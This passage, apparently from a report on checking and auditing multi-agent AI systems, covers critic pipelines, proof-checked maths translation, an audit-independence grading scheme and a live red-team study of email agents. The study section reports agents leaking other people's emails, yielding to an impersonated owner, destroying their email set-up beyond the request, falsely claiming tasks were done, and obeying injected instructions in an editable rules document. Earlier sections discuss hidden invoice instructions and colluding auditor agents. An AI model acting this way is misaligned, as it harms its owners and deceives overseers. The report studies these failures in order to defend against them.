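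No later study has clearly replicated the shares. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) prints the same category percentages as Cemri and colleagues, so its figures don't count as a second measurement. More useful is its comparison of runs with newer models, in which mistaken approvals were far more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the two dominant errors in failed runs were mistaken approval and ignoring another agent's input.

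Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve one of the systems, ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents as programmers, reviewers and executives. Its reviewers often made only superficial checks. They passed a chess program that compiled but had bugs in play, because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. On 32 programming tasks, clearer role instructions raised successes from 8 to 11, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. A different change raised them to 13, a gain of 15.6 points, though 19 tasks still failed. The main text describes this change as an added check against the overall goal of the task, but the appendix describes a loop that continues until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the work satisfies every review, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking against the goal. The five extra successes could also be partly luck.

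A larger study gives better evidence on what helps agents correct themselves. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that debate a question over several rounds. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error, which is almost true by definition, since a debate in which agents corrected their errors would probably not have failed. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%), but agents held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

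Pitre and colleagues then compared different designs on the same questions. When agents could retrieve documents, their failure rate on questions that combine several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval probably improved the agents' first answers as well as their corrections, so the drop doesn't reflect checking alone. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, with all of them looking at the same evidence, made no significant difference.

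### A planner, an executor and a critic

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a three-stage chain, which is simpler than a debate. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak ran eight arrangements of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 673 multiple-choice questions, which covered code and logic and included questions from school or university entrance exams. Each stage answers with a letter, so it is easy to see when a stage repairs a wrong answer or spoils a right one, which is hard to tell in a debate.

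The published repair rates run from 1.3% to 10.0%, in line with the "small fraction" that Reid and colleagues reported. But the rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those that the planner had already answered correctly. They also match the number of questions in only one of the three test sets, AGIEval. Converted back into counts, they reproduce the final scores on that set exactly, so this reading is almost certainly right. The counts for all eight arrangements together are:

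| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 228 |

Each later stage corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers it received and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Together, these stages reduced the number of errors by 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the planners' mistakes remained.

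The choice of models made a large difference. As planner, GPT-4o got roughly 106 of the 263 AGIEval questions wrong. When two more copies of GPT-4o followed it, 60 answers were still wrong, compared with 24 when Claude and Gemini followed it. Gemini alone got 20 wrong, so using it without the pipeline would have been slightly more accurate.

Barrak attributes large gains to structured handoffs. On the code questions, a chain of three Claude stages scored 61% without them and 98% with them. But in the structured pipelines, Claude was already right about 96% of the time as planner, before any other agent had seen its answer. Most of the gain must therefore come from something that changed at the first step, perhaps the prompt or the answer format, and very little can come from agents catching each other's mistakes.

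Multiple-choice questions are also unusually easy for a critic to check, because it can answer the question itself and compare letters. An agent that reviews a 40-page report or a finished booking usually can't redo the whole task.

### What a critic can learn from the previous agent's output

Barrak's critic received the original question, but some pipelines check each agent's part of the work without comparing the final result with the user's request. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap.

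Two employees might ask a travel assistant for a hotel in Sydney, one for two nights and the other for three. If the first agent writes "two nights" in both handoffs, the booking agent will reserve two nights for each employee. A critic that reads only the booking agent's output receives the same text both times, so it must give the same verdict on the correct booking and the wrong one. A more capable model would do no better, because the output doesn't show how many nights each employee requested. The critic could still catch an incomplete or inconsistent booking, such as one with a missing address or a checkout date before the arrival date, but it could not tell whether the booking matches the employee's request.

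A critic given the original request can catch the error but may still miss it. Barrak's critics had the question and still approved nearly three quarters of the wrong answers they received. If the critic also reads the previous agents' answers before judging, it may just agree with them. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second critic with the same text may add little.

One alternative is a fixed rule. *Maat* (2026) describes rules that run at each handoff and compare the output with an "anchor", a record of what the task requires. Other rules check that required fields are present and that names and other details stay the same between handoffs. Comparing the output with the anchor would catch the missing night in Sydney if the anchor comes from the employee's message. If the system builds the anchor from the first agent's summary, the anchor will contain the same mistake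 and the output will pass the check.

Another approach is to let an AI critic gather its own evidence. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic works in a copy of the agent's environment, where it can read anything but cannot make changes. It must check the agent's work against the live state of the app before judging it. For example, if an agent says it has sent an email, the critic could look in the sent folder. If the critic finds a problem, it writes a corrected next step, which the agent is instructed to run before continuing.

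Agents can ignore a correct warning. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" among its verification failures, alongside the absence of any re-check. *Ask Your Advisor* found something similar on software tasks: when agents did not choose when to consult a stronger model, ignored input was common in failed runs. A check is more useful if the work can't continue until somebody has dealt with the result.

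### Translating a mathematics reference into machine-checked form

Mathematics allows much stricter checks than travel booking. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, October 2026) describes a pipeline that translates formulas into Lean from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards agency NIST. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose proof checker tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic.

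In the first stage, drafting, an agent lists the equations in a chapter and records which ones depend on others. It writes each definition only once, so that every later statement uses the same version. Other agents then write the equations as Lean statements and leave the proofs blank. Mei and Douglas require every equation to either appear as a statement or have a written explanation for its absence, because an agent left alone may get stuck or skip work without reporting it.

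The pipeline then checks whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the source. One AI judge compares the two directly. In a separate check, called back-translation, an agent translates the Lean code into plain English. The pipeline removes comments first, so the agent has to describe the code itself rather than what its author intended. A judge then compares the English version with the source. Where possible, the pipeline also calculates both sides of the equation at sample values. If they differ, the statement fails, even if both AI judges approved it.

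Agents then write the missing proofs, and Lean checks them. A further mechanical test checks for empty proofs by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, usually because the assumptions contradict each other.

Statements that fail the checks go into files for human review. Auditor agents read these files first, fix simple mistakes such as a wrong sign convention, and prepare an analysis of the harder cases. Every statement they edit goes through the checks again. People decide which conventions to use, what the reference assumes without saying so, and whether an equation contains a misprint. Only a person can approve a statement that has failed the checks. In three cases, the committee responsible for the library confirmed that the printed equation was wrong.

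### What the proof checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions and definitions as written, barring a bug in Lean itself. This holds regardless of which AI model wrote the proof or how persuasive the explanation was. But Lean has no access to the reference work, so it can't check whether the statement means the same as the original formula. Of the project's 1,326 statements, 1,142 had complete proofs, but only 641 had passed verification. At least 501 therefore had a valid proof before anyone had confirmed that they were the right statements to prove.

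One formula shows how a proof can be valid but worthless because it rests on an impossible assumption. The formula concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. These are the points where the function equals zero. The reference lists them in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a list of all the zeros in one quadrant, ordered from left to right. No such list can exist, because there are zeros as close as you like to the left edge of the quadrant, so none can come first.

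The assumptions were therefore contradictory, so anything could be proved from them. In the same way, it is technically true that every whole number that is both odd and even is greater than a million. The proof compiled, and the statement passed the AI checks on meaning. Of the methods that Mei and Douglas tested, only the test for empty proofs caught the error.

### How well the combined checks worked

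Mei and Douglas compared their combined checks with single AI judges and with LeanScorer, which has an AI model grade each component of a statement. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

| Method | Formulas from the NIST library | Undergraduate problems | Graduate problems |
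|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 9.2% / 14.7% | 1.9% / 38.4% |
| One GPT-5.5 judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 14.8% / 8.0% | 4.4% / 11.4% |
| One Opus 4.6 judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 21.4% / 0.6% | 9.2% / 3.3% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% | 4.0% / 31.4% |

The combined checks accepted the fewest errors on all three sets, but also raised many false alarms. Strictness alone probably doesn't explain the result, because on the undergraduate problems the combined checks accepted fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms than LeanScorer.

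The comparison on the NIST formulas is less fair because it favors methods that helped select the errors. The set includes 100 errors from the project's own history, and the numerical check or the test for empty proofs originally found 76 of them.

On the undergraduate problems, the mechanical checks added little, raising the number of flagged statements from 203 with the AI checks on meaning alone to 208. Most of the advantage over a single GPT-5.5 judge there seems to come from back-translation, which is also an AI judgement but makes the comparison in a different way. Mechanical checks also cover only some statements. For instance, the numerical check can't evaluate an infinite sum, and it can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points. It also relies on AI in practice, since the experiments used nearly 4,000 model calls to run it.

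The numerical check was much more valuable on the graduate problems. It flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all 41. Most of the defects were in the original problems, not the translations. One problem claimed that a certain error could never exceed a fixed constant times |z|². For the function e^z, the error in the simplest approximation is about |z| when z is small, so the constant would have to be about 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean translation was faithful to this false claim, and all the AI judges approved it.

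There is less evidence about how well the people and the auditor agents catch errors. Human reviewers rejected only one of 100 sampled statements that had already passed verification and had complete proofs, which suggests that few errors remain in that group. But Mei and Douglas did not plant errors to measure how many the auditors or the human experts would miss. The work took fairly little human time, with two person-months spent on about 1,000 entries.

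### Comparing the work with the original

Few tasks outside mathematics have a proof checker like Lean. No such program can decide whether water damage was "sudden" under an insurance policy. Other parts of the design carry over more easily. A fixed rule is enough to check the dates in the roof claim. For questions that need judgement, one agent could describe in plain words what the proposed payment covers, without seeing the policyholder's form. Another agent could then compare that description with the form, instead of giving a second opinion on the agents' record. Either check could stop the payment until a person resolves any discrepancy.

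Comparing the record with the form cannot catch an error in the form itself. If the policyholder had written 3 June instead of 28 May, the record would still match the form, just as the Lean translation matched the false statement about e^z. To catch the wrong date, the insurer would need evidence from outside the claim, such as weather records.

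## An invoice-checking agent audited in three ways

An auditor who relies on an agent's own logs depends on evidence produced by the system under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way of grading audits that accounts for this dependence and two other kinds. They apply it to a hypothetical procurement agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, flags mismatches and drafts findings. Without building or testing the agent, they work out what three different audits of it could find under stated assumptions.

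### Three questions about an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander assess an auditor's independence with three questions and grade each answer from 0 to 3. Professional codes for accountants instead treat independence as yes or no, depending on whether the auditor has a compromising interest.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and the agent share? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
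|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider who invents a record before it enters the log |
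| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, on the argument that a company seeking an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the regulator's auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

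For grade 2 evidence, software signs each of the agent's actions and adds it to a log. An outside witness keeps a fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from its contents that stops matching if somebody later edits an entry. For grade 3, the agent also runs inside a sealed area of a computer chip, which certifies the code that produced each record. This makes it hard to invent a record before the log receives it.

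An AI system may gather evidence but may not issue the audit opinion, whatever the grades. A named person signs the opinion and has the authority to withhold it, so the signature is a human challenge point.

### Four faults and three audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four faults. In the first, a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it and suppresses a warning. In the second, a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details. In the third, an operator edits the log of exceptions after the fact. In the fourth, the procurement agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

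The weakest audit is a self-report, in which the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. It scores 0 on all three questions. The agent may notice a duplicate invoice during its ordinary work, but its statement can't reveal the ones it missed and wouldn't expose an edited log. Secret coordination is impossible only because there is no second agent.

For the internal audit, the company's audit team runs a second agent over the provider's logs, using the same model family and data connections as the first. The audit scores 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, no better than the self-report. A hidden instruction that fools the first agent tends to fool the second. An operator can still rewrite the logs, and the shared model may make it easier for the two agents to coordinate.

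The external audit scores 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2. An outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program, and the agent's records have both kinds of protection. The program catches the duplicate invoice every time, and an edit to the log breaks the fingerprint. The two agents share no vendor or tools through which they could coordinate. The auditor may still miss the hidden instruction, but its chance of doing so is now nearly unrelated to the agent's. The audit could reach grade 3 with the same technology if someone else appointed and paid the firm.

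### Where the 5.9% comes from

To put numbers on these audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure, in which several checkers fail at once for one shared reason. Engineers have used it since the 1970s for backup systems in places such as nuclear plants. Let g be the chance that a shared cause makes both the agent and the auditor miss a fault, and let q be the chance that either one misses it for unrelated reasons when there is no shared cause. Then

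chance that one misses = g + (1 − g)q

chance that both miss = g + (1 − g)q²

For the internal audit, the calculation assumes that the agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so g is 0.09 and q is about 0.011. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. The second agent also misses the 90 with a shared cause but catches about 9.9 of the other 10, or 9.9% of what the first agent missed. The team may not disclose every fault it finds, so the calculation includes a 0.6 chance of reporting. The internal audit therefore finds and reports about 5.9% of the first agent's misses (0.6 × 9.9%).

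The calculation for the external audit assumes that only 5% of misses have a shared cause and that the chance of reporting is 0.9. Of the missed faults, the auditor then catches 85.9% and reports 77.3%. Detection is certain for the duplicate invoice and the edited log, so only the chance of reporting matters.

| Fault the agent missed | Self-report | Internal audit, same model family | External audit, different tools, protected records |
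|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction suppresses a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice with altered payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Operator edits the log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Agents secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

All of these percentages are calculated from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared rather than measured, and the researchers warn against quoting them as detection rates for a real system. When they vary the shared-cause figure from 80% to 95% and the chance of reporting from 0.4 to 0.8, the 5.9% result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros for the internal audit come from a separate assumption, that ordinary logs hold no usable trace of an edit or of secret coordination, so they don't depend on either value.

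The 5.9% also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, because the calculation assumes they only pass on what the second agent catches. A team that opened a sample of invoices and phoned the suppliers would presumably do better.

The assumption that 90% of misses have a shared cause looks high compared with the available measurements. It corresponds to an error correlation of 0.89 between the two agents, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about 0.40 between AI judges from the same company. At 0.40, the second agent would catch 54% of the missed faults, and the team would report about 32%. But judging text is a different task from checking invoices, and two copies of one model probably fail together more often than two models from one company. The 90% is plausible for an instruction written to fool that model, but harder to defend for a duplicate invoice.

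The 5% for the external audit may be too low. It is the top of the range that an industrial safety standard gives for backup electronics of different designs. Ghanem and Al-Bander read Kohli's panel of judges as implying a figure of up to 46%, even with models from seven families. If the external firm's AI did no better than that, it would report 45.8% of hidden instructions instead of 77.3%, which is still far above 5.9%.

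### Hiring outsiders or changing the tools

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a company with a limited budget would do much better by giving its own auditors different tools than by hiring an outside firm. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records reports only 8.9% of hidden instructions, while an internal team with different tools and protected records reports 51.6%.

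This comparison depends heavily on the 90% assumption. With a correlation of 0.40 between the firm's AI and the agent, the outside firm would report about 49%, making the two options almost equal. The case for changing the tools first is therefore weaker than it looks, at least until someone measures how often an agent and an auditor from the same model family miss the same faults.

The argument for protecting the records is stronger because it doesn't depend on the 90% figure. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor with entirely different tools but only ordinary logs. In the model, this auditor reports 85.9% of hidden instructions and every duplicate invoice, but no edited logs or secret coordination.

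That audit and the one by the internal team with different tools both have an overall grade of 1, although their worst results are 0% and 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. When two audits had different overall grades, the one with the higher grade had a better worst-case result in 70.5% of pairs, the same result in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. Averaging the three grades overstated the worst-case result in 92.2% of combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade. They recommend publishing all three grades and treating the lowest as a summary.

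Adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping in this model. If 9% of faults have a cause that defeats the whole model family, those faults get past any number of auditors from that family. Taiko Toeda, who reran the study's code, pointed out that data on pairs of checkers can't establish such a floor on the miss rate. For nine reviewers from different vendors, the common-cause model implies that 4.6% of faults get past all of them. If faults instead vary smoothly in difficulty, the same miss rate and correlation imply only 0.9%. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three to tell which is closer to the truth. Ghanem and Al-Bander now accept that their floor estimates are upper limits.

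### What AI reviewers have caught in tests

Some studies have measured how well AI agents check other agents' work, though none tests the 5.9% directly. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same 45 accounting workpapers, each completed by a randomly chosen model, and told them to correct any errors. Before review, 13 of the workpapers passed every check. Afterward, 15 to 28 did, depending on the reviewer. The weakest reviewers reduced the number of failing workpapers by 6%, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, by 47%. These are net figures, because some workpapers got worse. Reviewers had to fix the errors, not just notice them, and usually came from a different model family than the model that had completed the workpaper.

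Some strong models did worse at correcting a workpaper than at completing one from scratch. For GPT-6 Astra, 44% of the workpapers it completed itself passed, compared with 33% of those it reviewed after another model had completed them. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 45 tasks and each was reviewed once. It would also be consistent with a reviewer that tends to accept existing answers, in which case redoing the work separately would be the better check.

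Licensed auditors who examined the completed workpapers also found a recurring error. Agents sometimes confirmed an amount against a report the client had prepared when they should have used a bank statement. An auditing agent can therefore rely on the client's version even when independent evidence is available.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) offers some evidence against the worry about shared models. Its usual auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, belonged to the same family as two of the agents under audit. The researchers gave auditors from three model families five runs in which agents were known to have gamed their evaluation, and every auditor flagged all five. But this is a small number of fairly obvious cases, and none of them tested whether an auditor catches problems that the agent overlooked. An auditor that shares the agent's blind spots may miss those problems, even if it recognises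 a trick that it would also use.

### Protected records can still be incomplete

Evidence that nobody can alter may still cover only part of what happened. Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, showed this when it applied the grades to its own records. Its software had read 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times. The company excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases it had stopped exactly at its limit of about eight megabytes. A valid fingerprint of those eight megabytes proves nothing about the rest of the page.

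The procurement agent could have the same problem. A protected log might prove that it checked 500 invoices without showing that another 200 never reached it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of scope: whether the observation finished, which set of items it came from, and what was left out and why. Without this statement, an auditor may use the record only to support conclusions about what it directly covers. They keep scope separate from the evidence grade because stronger protection against tampering doesn't make a record more complete.

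Sealed hardware has a similar limit, since it can certify which code ran but not that the code behaved correctly. It doesn't improve the results in this case study, because tamper-evident logs are enough for all four faults. It would matter if there were a fifth fault in which somebody invented records before they entered the log. Every audit with an evidence grade below 3 would then have a worst-case result of zero.

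Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that their model ignores false alarms, so it will always favour more auditing. Suppose 1,000 invoices pass a first check and ten of them are bad. A second check that misses the same ten and wrongly blocks 50 good invoices leaves ten bad ones among 950, a slightly higher proportion than before. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a seeded-error test to replace the declared values with measured ones. It would use the four faults and invented records to compare auditors with different grades.

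### Four levels of assurance, and whether continuous audits are enough

An alternative to adding independent checks is to make the audit itself much stronger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for stronger audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, partly because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are their own loose estimates.

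| Level | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
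| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon.

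These levels mostly describe how long the auditors stay and how much they can see, while Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades describe how much the auditor and the evidence depend on the system under audit. A long audit with deep access could still use the developer's own model to read logs that the developer can edit.

The plan includes continuous monitoring from AAL-2 upwards. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. For the insurer's claims agents, this would address unannounced model updates by the vendor. Monitoring would also catch the gradual drift in the notes file better than an annual audit, if the monitor compared decisions with the policy.

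But running a check more often doesn't make it independent. A monitor that shares a blind spot with the agents will miss the same fault whether it runs every hour or once a year. At AAL-3, the auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended. Only AAL-4 requires verification by several teams with no shared dependencies, as well as attacks on the verification tools. Continuous auditing therefore includes independent verification only at the top level, where Brundage and colleagues make it a separate requirement. Below that level, somebody has to add it. For an organisation like the insurer, which could hardly spend millions on auditing four agents, a fixed rule that compares each payment with the original form would be far cheaper.

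The two proposals also differ over internal auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's own audit team independent enough to provide credible assurance, but in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model such a team can do well with the right tools and records. Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with deception and commercial pressure, which Ghanem and Al-Bander reduce to a single number, the chance of reporting.

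Recent policy has dealt mainly with who controls the auditor, and it hasn't settled that question. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter standards. California adopted two laws on AI evaluators the same month. The legislator behind them noted that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an evaluator whom the developer pays scores at most 2 for control, and they say that auditors who qualify for a 3 barely exist.

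### Auditing the auditing agents

If AI agents do part of an audit, someone has to check how well they do it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail and showed them a system in which agents suggest attacks on a shopping assistant, flag failures and draft reports. The practitioners wanted to know when the attack methods had last been updated and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. One described the job as managing "the red teaming agents" instead of doing the red-teaming. Another warned that generated prompts tend to converge on averages, which would narrow what an audit explores.

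They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix. The results before and after are comparable only if the auditing agents stay the same or the auditors record what changed. Otherwise, failures could drop because the shopping assistant improved or because a new version of the detector catches fewer of them. Four people from one industry can't show how common these concerns are, but the reasoning applies to any audit that relies on agents.

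In Park and colleagues' own system, the auditing agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so the audit would score poorly for shared components. In a trial with 71 students, the detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, but in their final verdicts the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. Many of the flags may have been false alarms, but no expert independently judged the exchanges, so the number is unknown. The students submitted 150 of the agents' 160 draft reports unedited.

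Other evaluations have similar weaknesses. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and used one of the five to score them all, which the paper lists as a limitation. Fixed-rule detectors avoid that overlap, but in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), they followed their rules correctly and still gave an incomplete or misleading description of what an agent had done.

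The most direct check on an auditing agent is a seeded-error test. *AuditBench* (2026) runs one with 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours and, in many cases, not to confess to them. The auditing agent's success varied greatly with the training method, so a high score on one kind of hidden behaviour is poor evidence about another. Some auditing tools that performed well by themselves didn't improve the agent's results when it used them, so testing each tool separately isn't enough for auditing agents either. A full test should also include clean cases to show how often the agent raises a false alarm.

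## Twenty researchers test live agents for two weeks

A seeded-error test covers only the faults that somebody has thought to plant. In February 2026, a group led from Northeastern University looked for other faults by giving six AI agents email accounts and other real tools, then inviting twenty people to try to make the agents fail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven failures in detail, along with five cases in which the agents mostly resisted.

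### The agents and the testers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and other tools so it can work as a personal assistant. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual computer, which had 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents messaged people and each other by email and on Discord, a group chat service. They could also edit the text files that held their long-term memory and operating instructions.

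Every agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. The twenty testers, all volunteers, were AI researchers from the lab and interested collaborators. They worked without a script, and Shapira and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses creatively and try to "break" the agents. Some made ordinary requests, while others impersonated owners or applied emotional pressure. According to the *Agents of Chaos* project page by Shapira (2026), the agents went live on 2 February and the study ended on 17 February.

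The agents were less autonomous than this set-up suggests. They could wake every half hour or schedule their own tasks, but they rarely did so unless someone told them to, and people started most of their actions. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of how they behave when left alone together.

### Obeying people who were not the owner

One tester complained to Ash about lost emails and an urgent deadline. Ash responded by giving the tester a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the tester, and later the full text of nine. Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted invented bank, medical and identity details. It refused a direct request for the identity number but revealed it when a tester asked for the whole email.

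A test of Jarvis alone could have found this if it included the indirect request, but Jarvis would have passed a test that asked only the direct question. A log review would also have shown the disclosure if the reviewer knew who was entitled to read the emails, but only after they had been disclosed. The live testers had the advantage of being able to try something else after a refusal.

Persistence mattered even more for impersonation. Several researchers tried to pass as an agent's owner and failed. When one of them adopted the owner's display name, Ash detected the different underlying account and refused to cooperate. The researcher then started a new private conversation, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusal. There it accepted the false identity, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative control. In a scripted test limited to one conversation, Ash would have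 appeared to resist impersonation.

It is less clear which ordinary requests the agents should have refused. Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* reports that the agents were instructed to help any researcher who asked for administrative help. Those instructions could cover listing files for a colleague of the owner, but not giving a stranger other people's emails. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents have no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow, because the model receives the owner's orders, a stranger's message and the contents of a document all as text.

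### Destroying more than was asked

Natalie Shapira, who led the study, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned in a public channel that the secret existed. Shapira asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after looking for alternatives it proposed resetting its entire email set-up. Shapira approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. The reset cut Ash off from its email, and Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, had to reinstall the software.

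An approval step protects the owner only if the request goes to someone with the authority to approve it. Ash asked for approval before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the email gone. Wendler, who owned the system, heard about the reset afterwards. The insurer would have the same problem if its payment agent asked policyholders to approve their own payments.

Testing Ash separately would probably have exposed this failure only if the test environment also lacked the deletion tool, and a simplified test version of the system might well have included it. Shapira found the problem in the live test partly by luck, while testing whether Ash could keep a secret.

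### Reporting success when the email was still there

After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone. Wendler opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had affected only the software on Ash's own machine. (Northeastern University's account describes agents "erasing entire email servers", which overstates what happened in this case.)

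A log reviewer would have seen a completed reset followed by a claim of deletion consistent with it. Shapira, the live tester, could rely only on what Ash told her. Wendler discovered that the claim was false because he had his own access to the mailbox. An automated test of Ash alone could also have discovered this if it scored the contents of the mailbox instead of Ash's reply.

Ash made other misleading reports during the study. When a tester asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would never stop and said that the set-up was complete. It also told a researcher that it had erased their details, although the current conversation still contained them.

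*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common such reports are in 1,730 failed attempts by AI agents at simulated customer-service tasks. In airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of their failures, compared with only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. The lower figure is encouraging for independent verification, but the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani says that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

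Advani also tested whether AI judges could spot the false claims by reading records of the conversations. Even with the full task specification, no judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success, and false successes usually contain one.

Judges may do better when they can see the result itself. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh AI judge that saw only the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images, but they made most of their claims without checking again. These catch rates don't measure how many true claims the judge would have rejected,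 so they are not directly comparable with Advani's 65%.

The check also has to cover the whole task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded its work to the wrong copy of the project. In a multi-agent system, other agents can also pass on a false report like this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those in the Northeastern study, can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. If the insurer's payment agent reports that it has cancelled a payment, somebody should therefore check the bank account.

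### Passing a compromised document to another agent

A tester persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the document was on an outside website where the tester could edit it. The tester later added harmful instructions disguised as ordinary rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the tester reworded them until it complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked.

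Shapira and colleagues regard this as extending the tester's control to a second agent. However, they don't describe Jarvis acting on the rules. The case therefore shows that one agent can expose another to a compromised document, but not how often the second agent would obey it.

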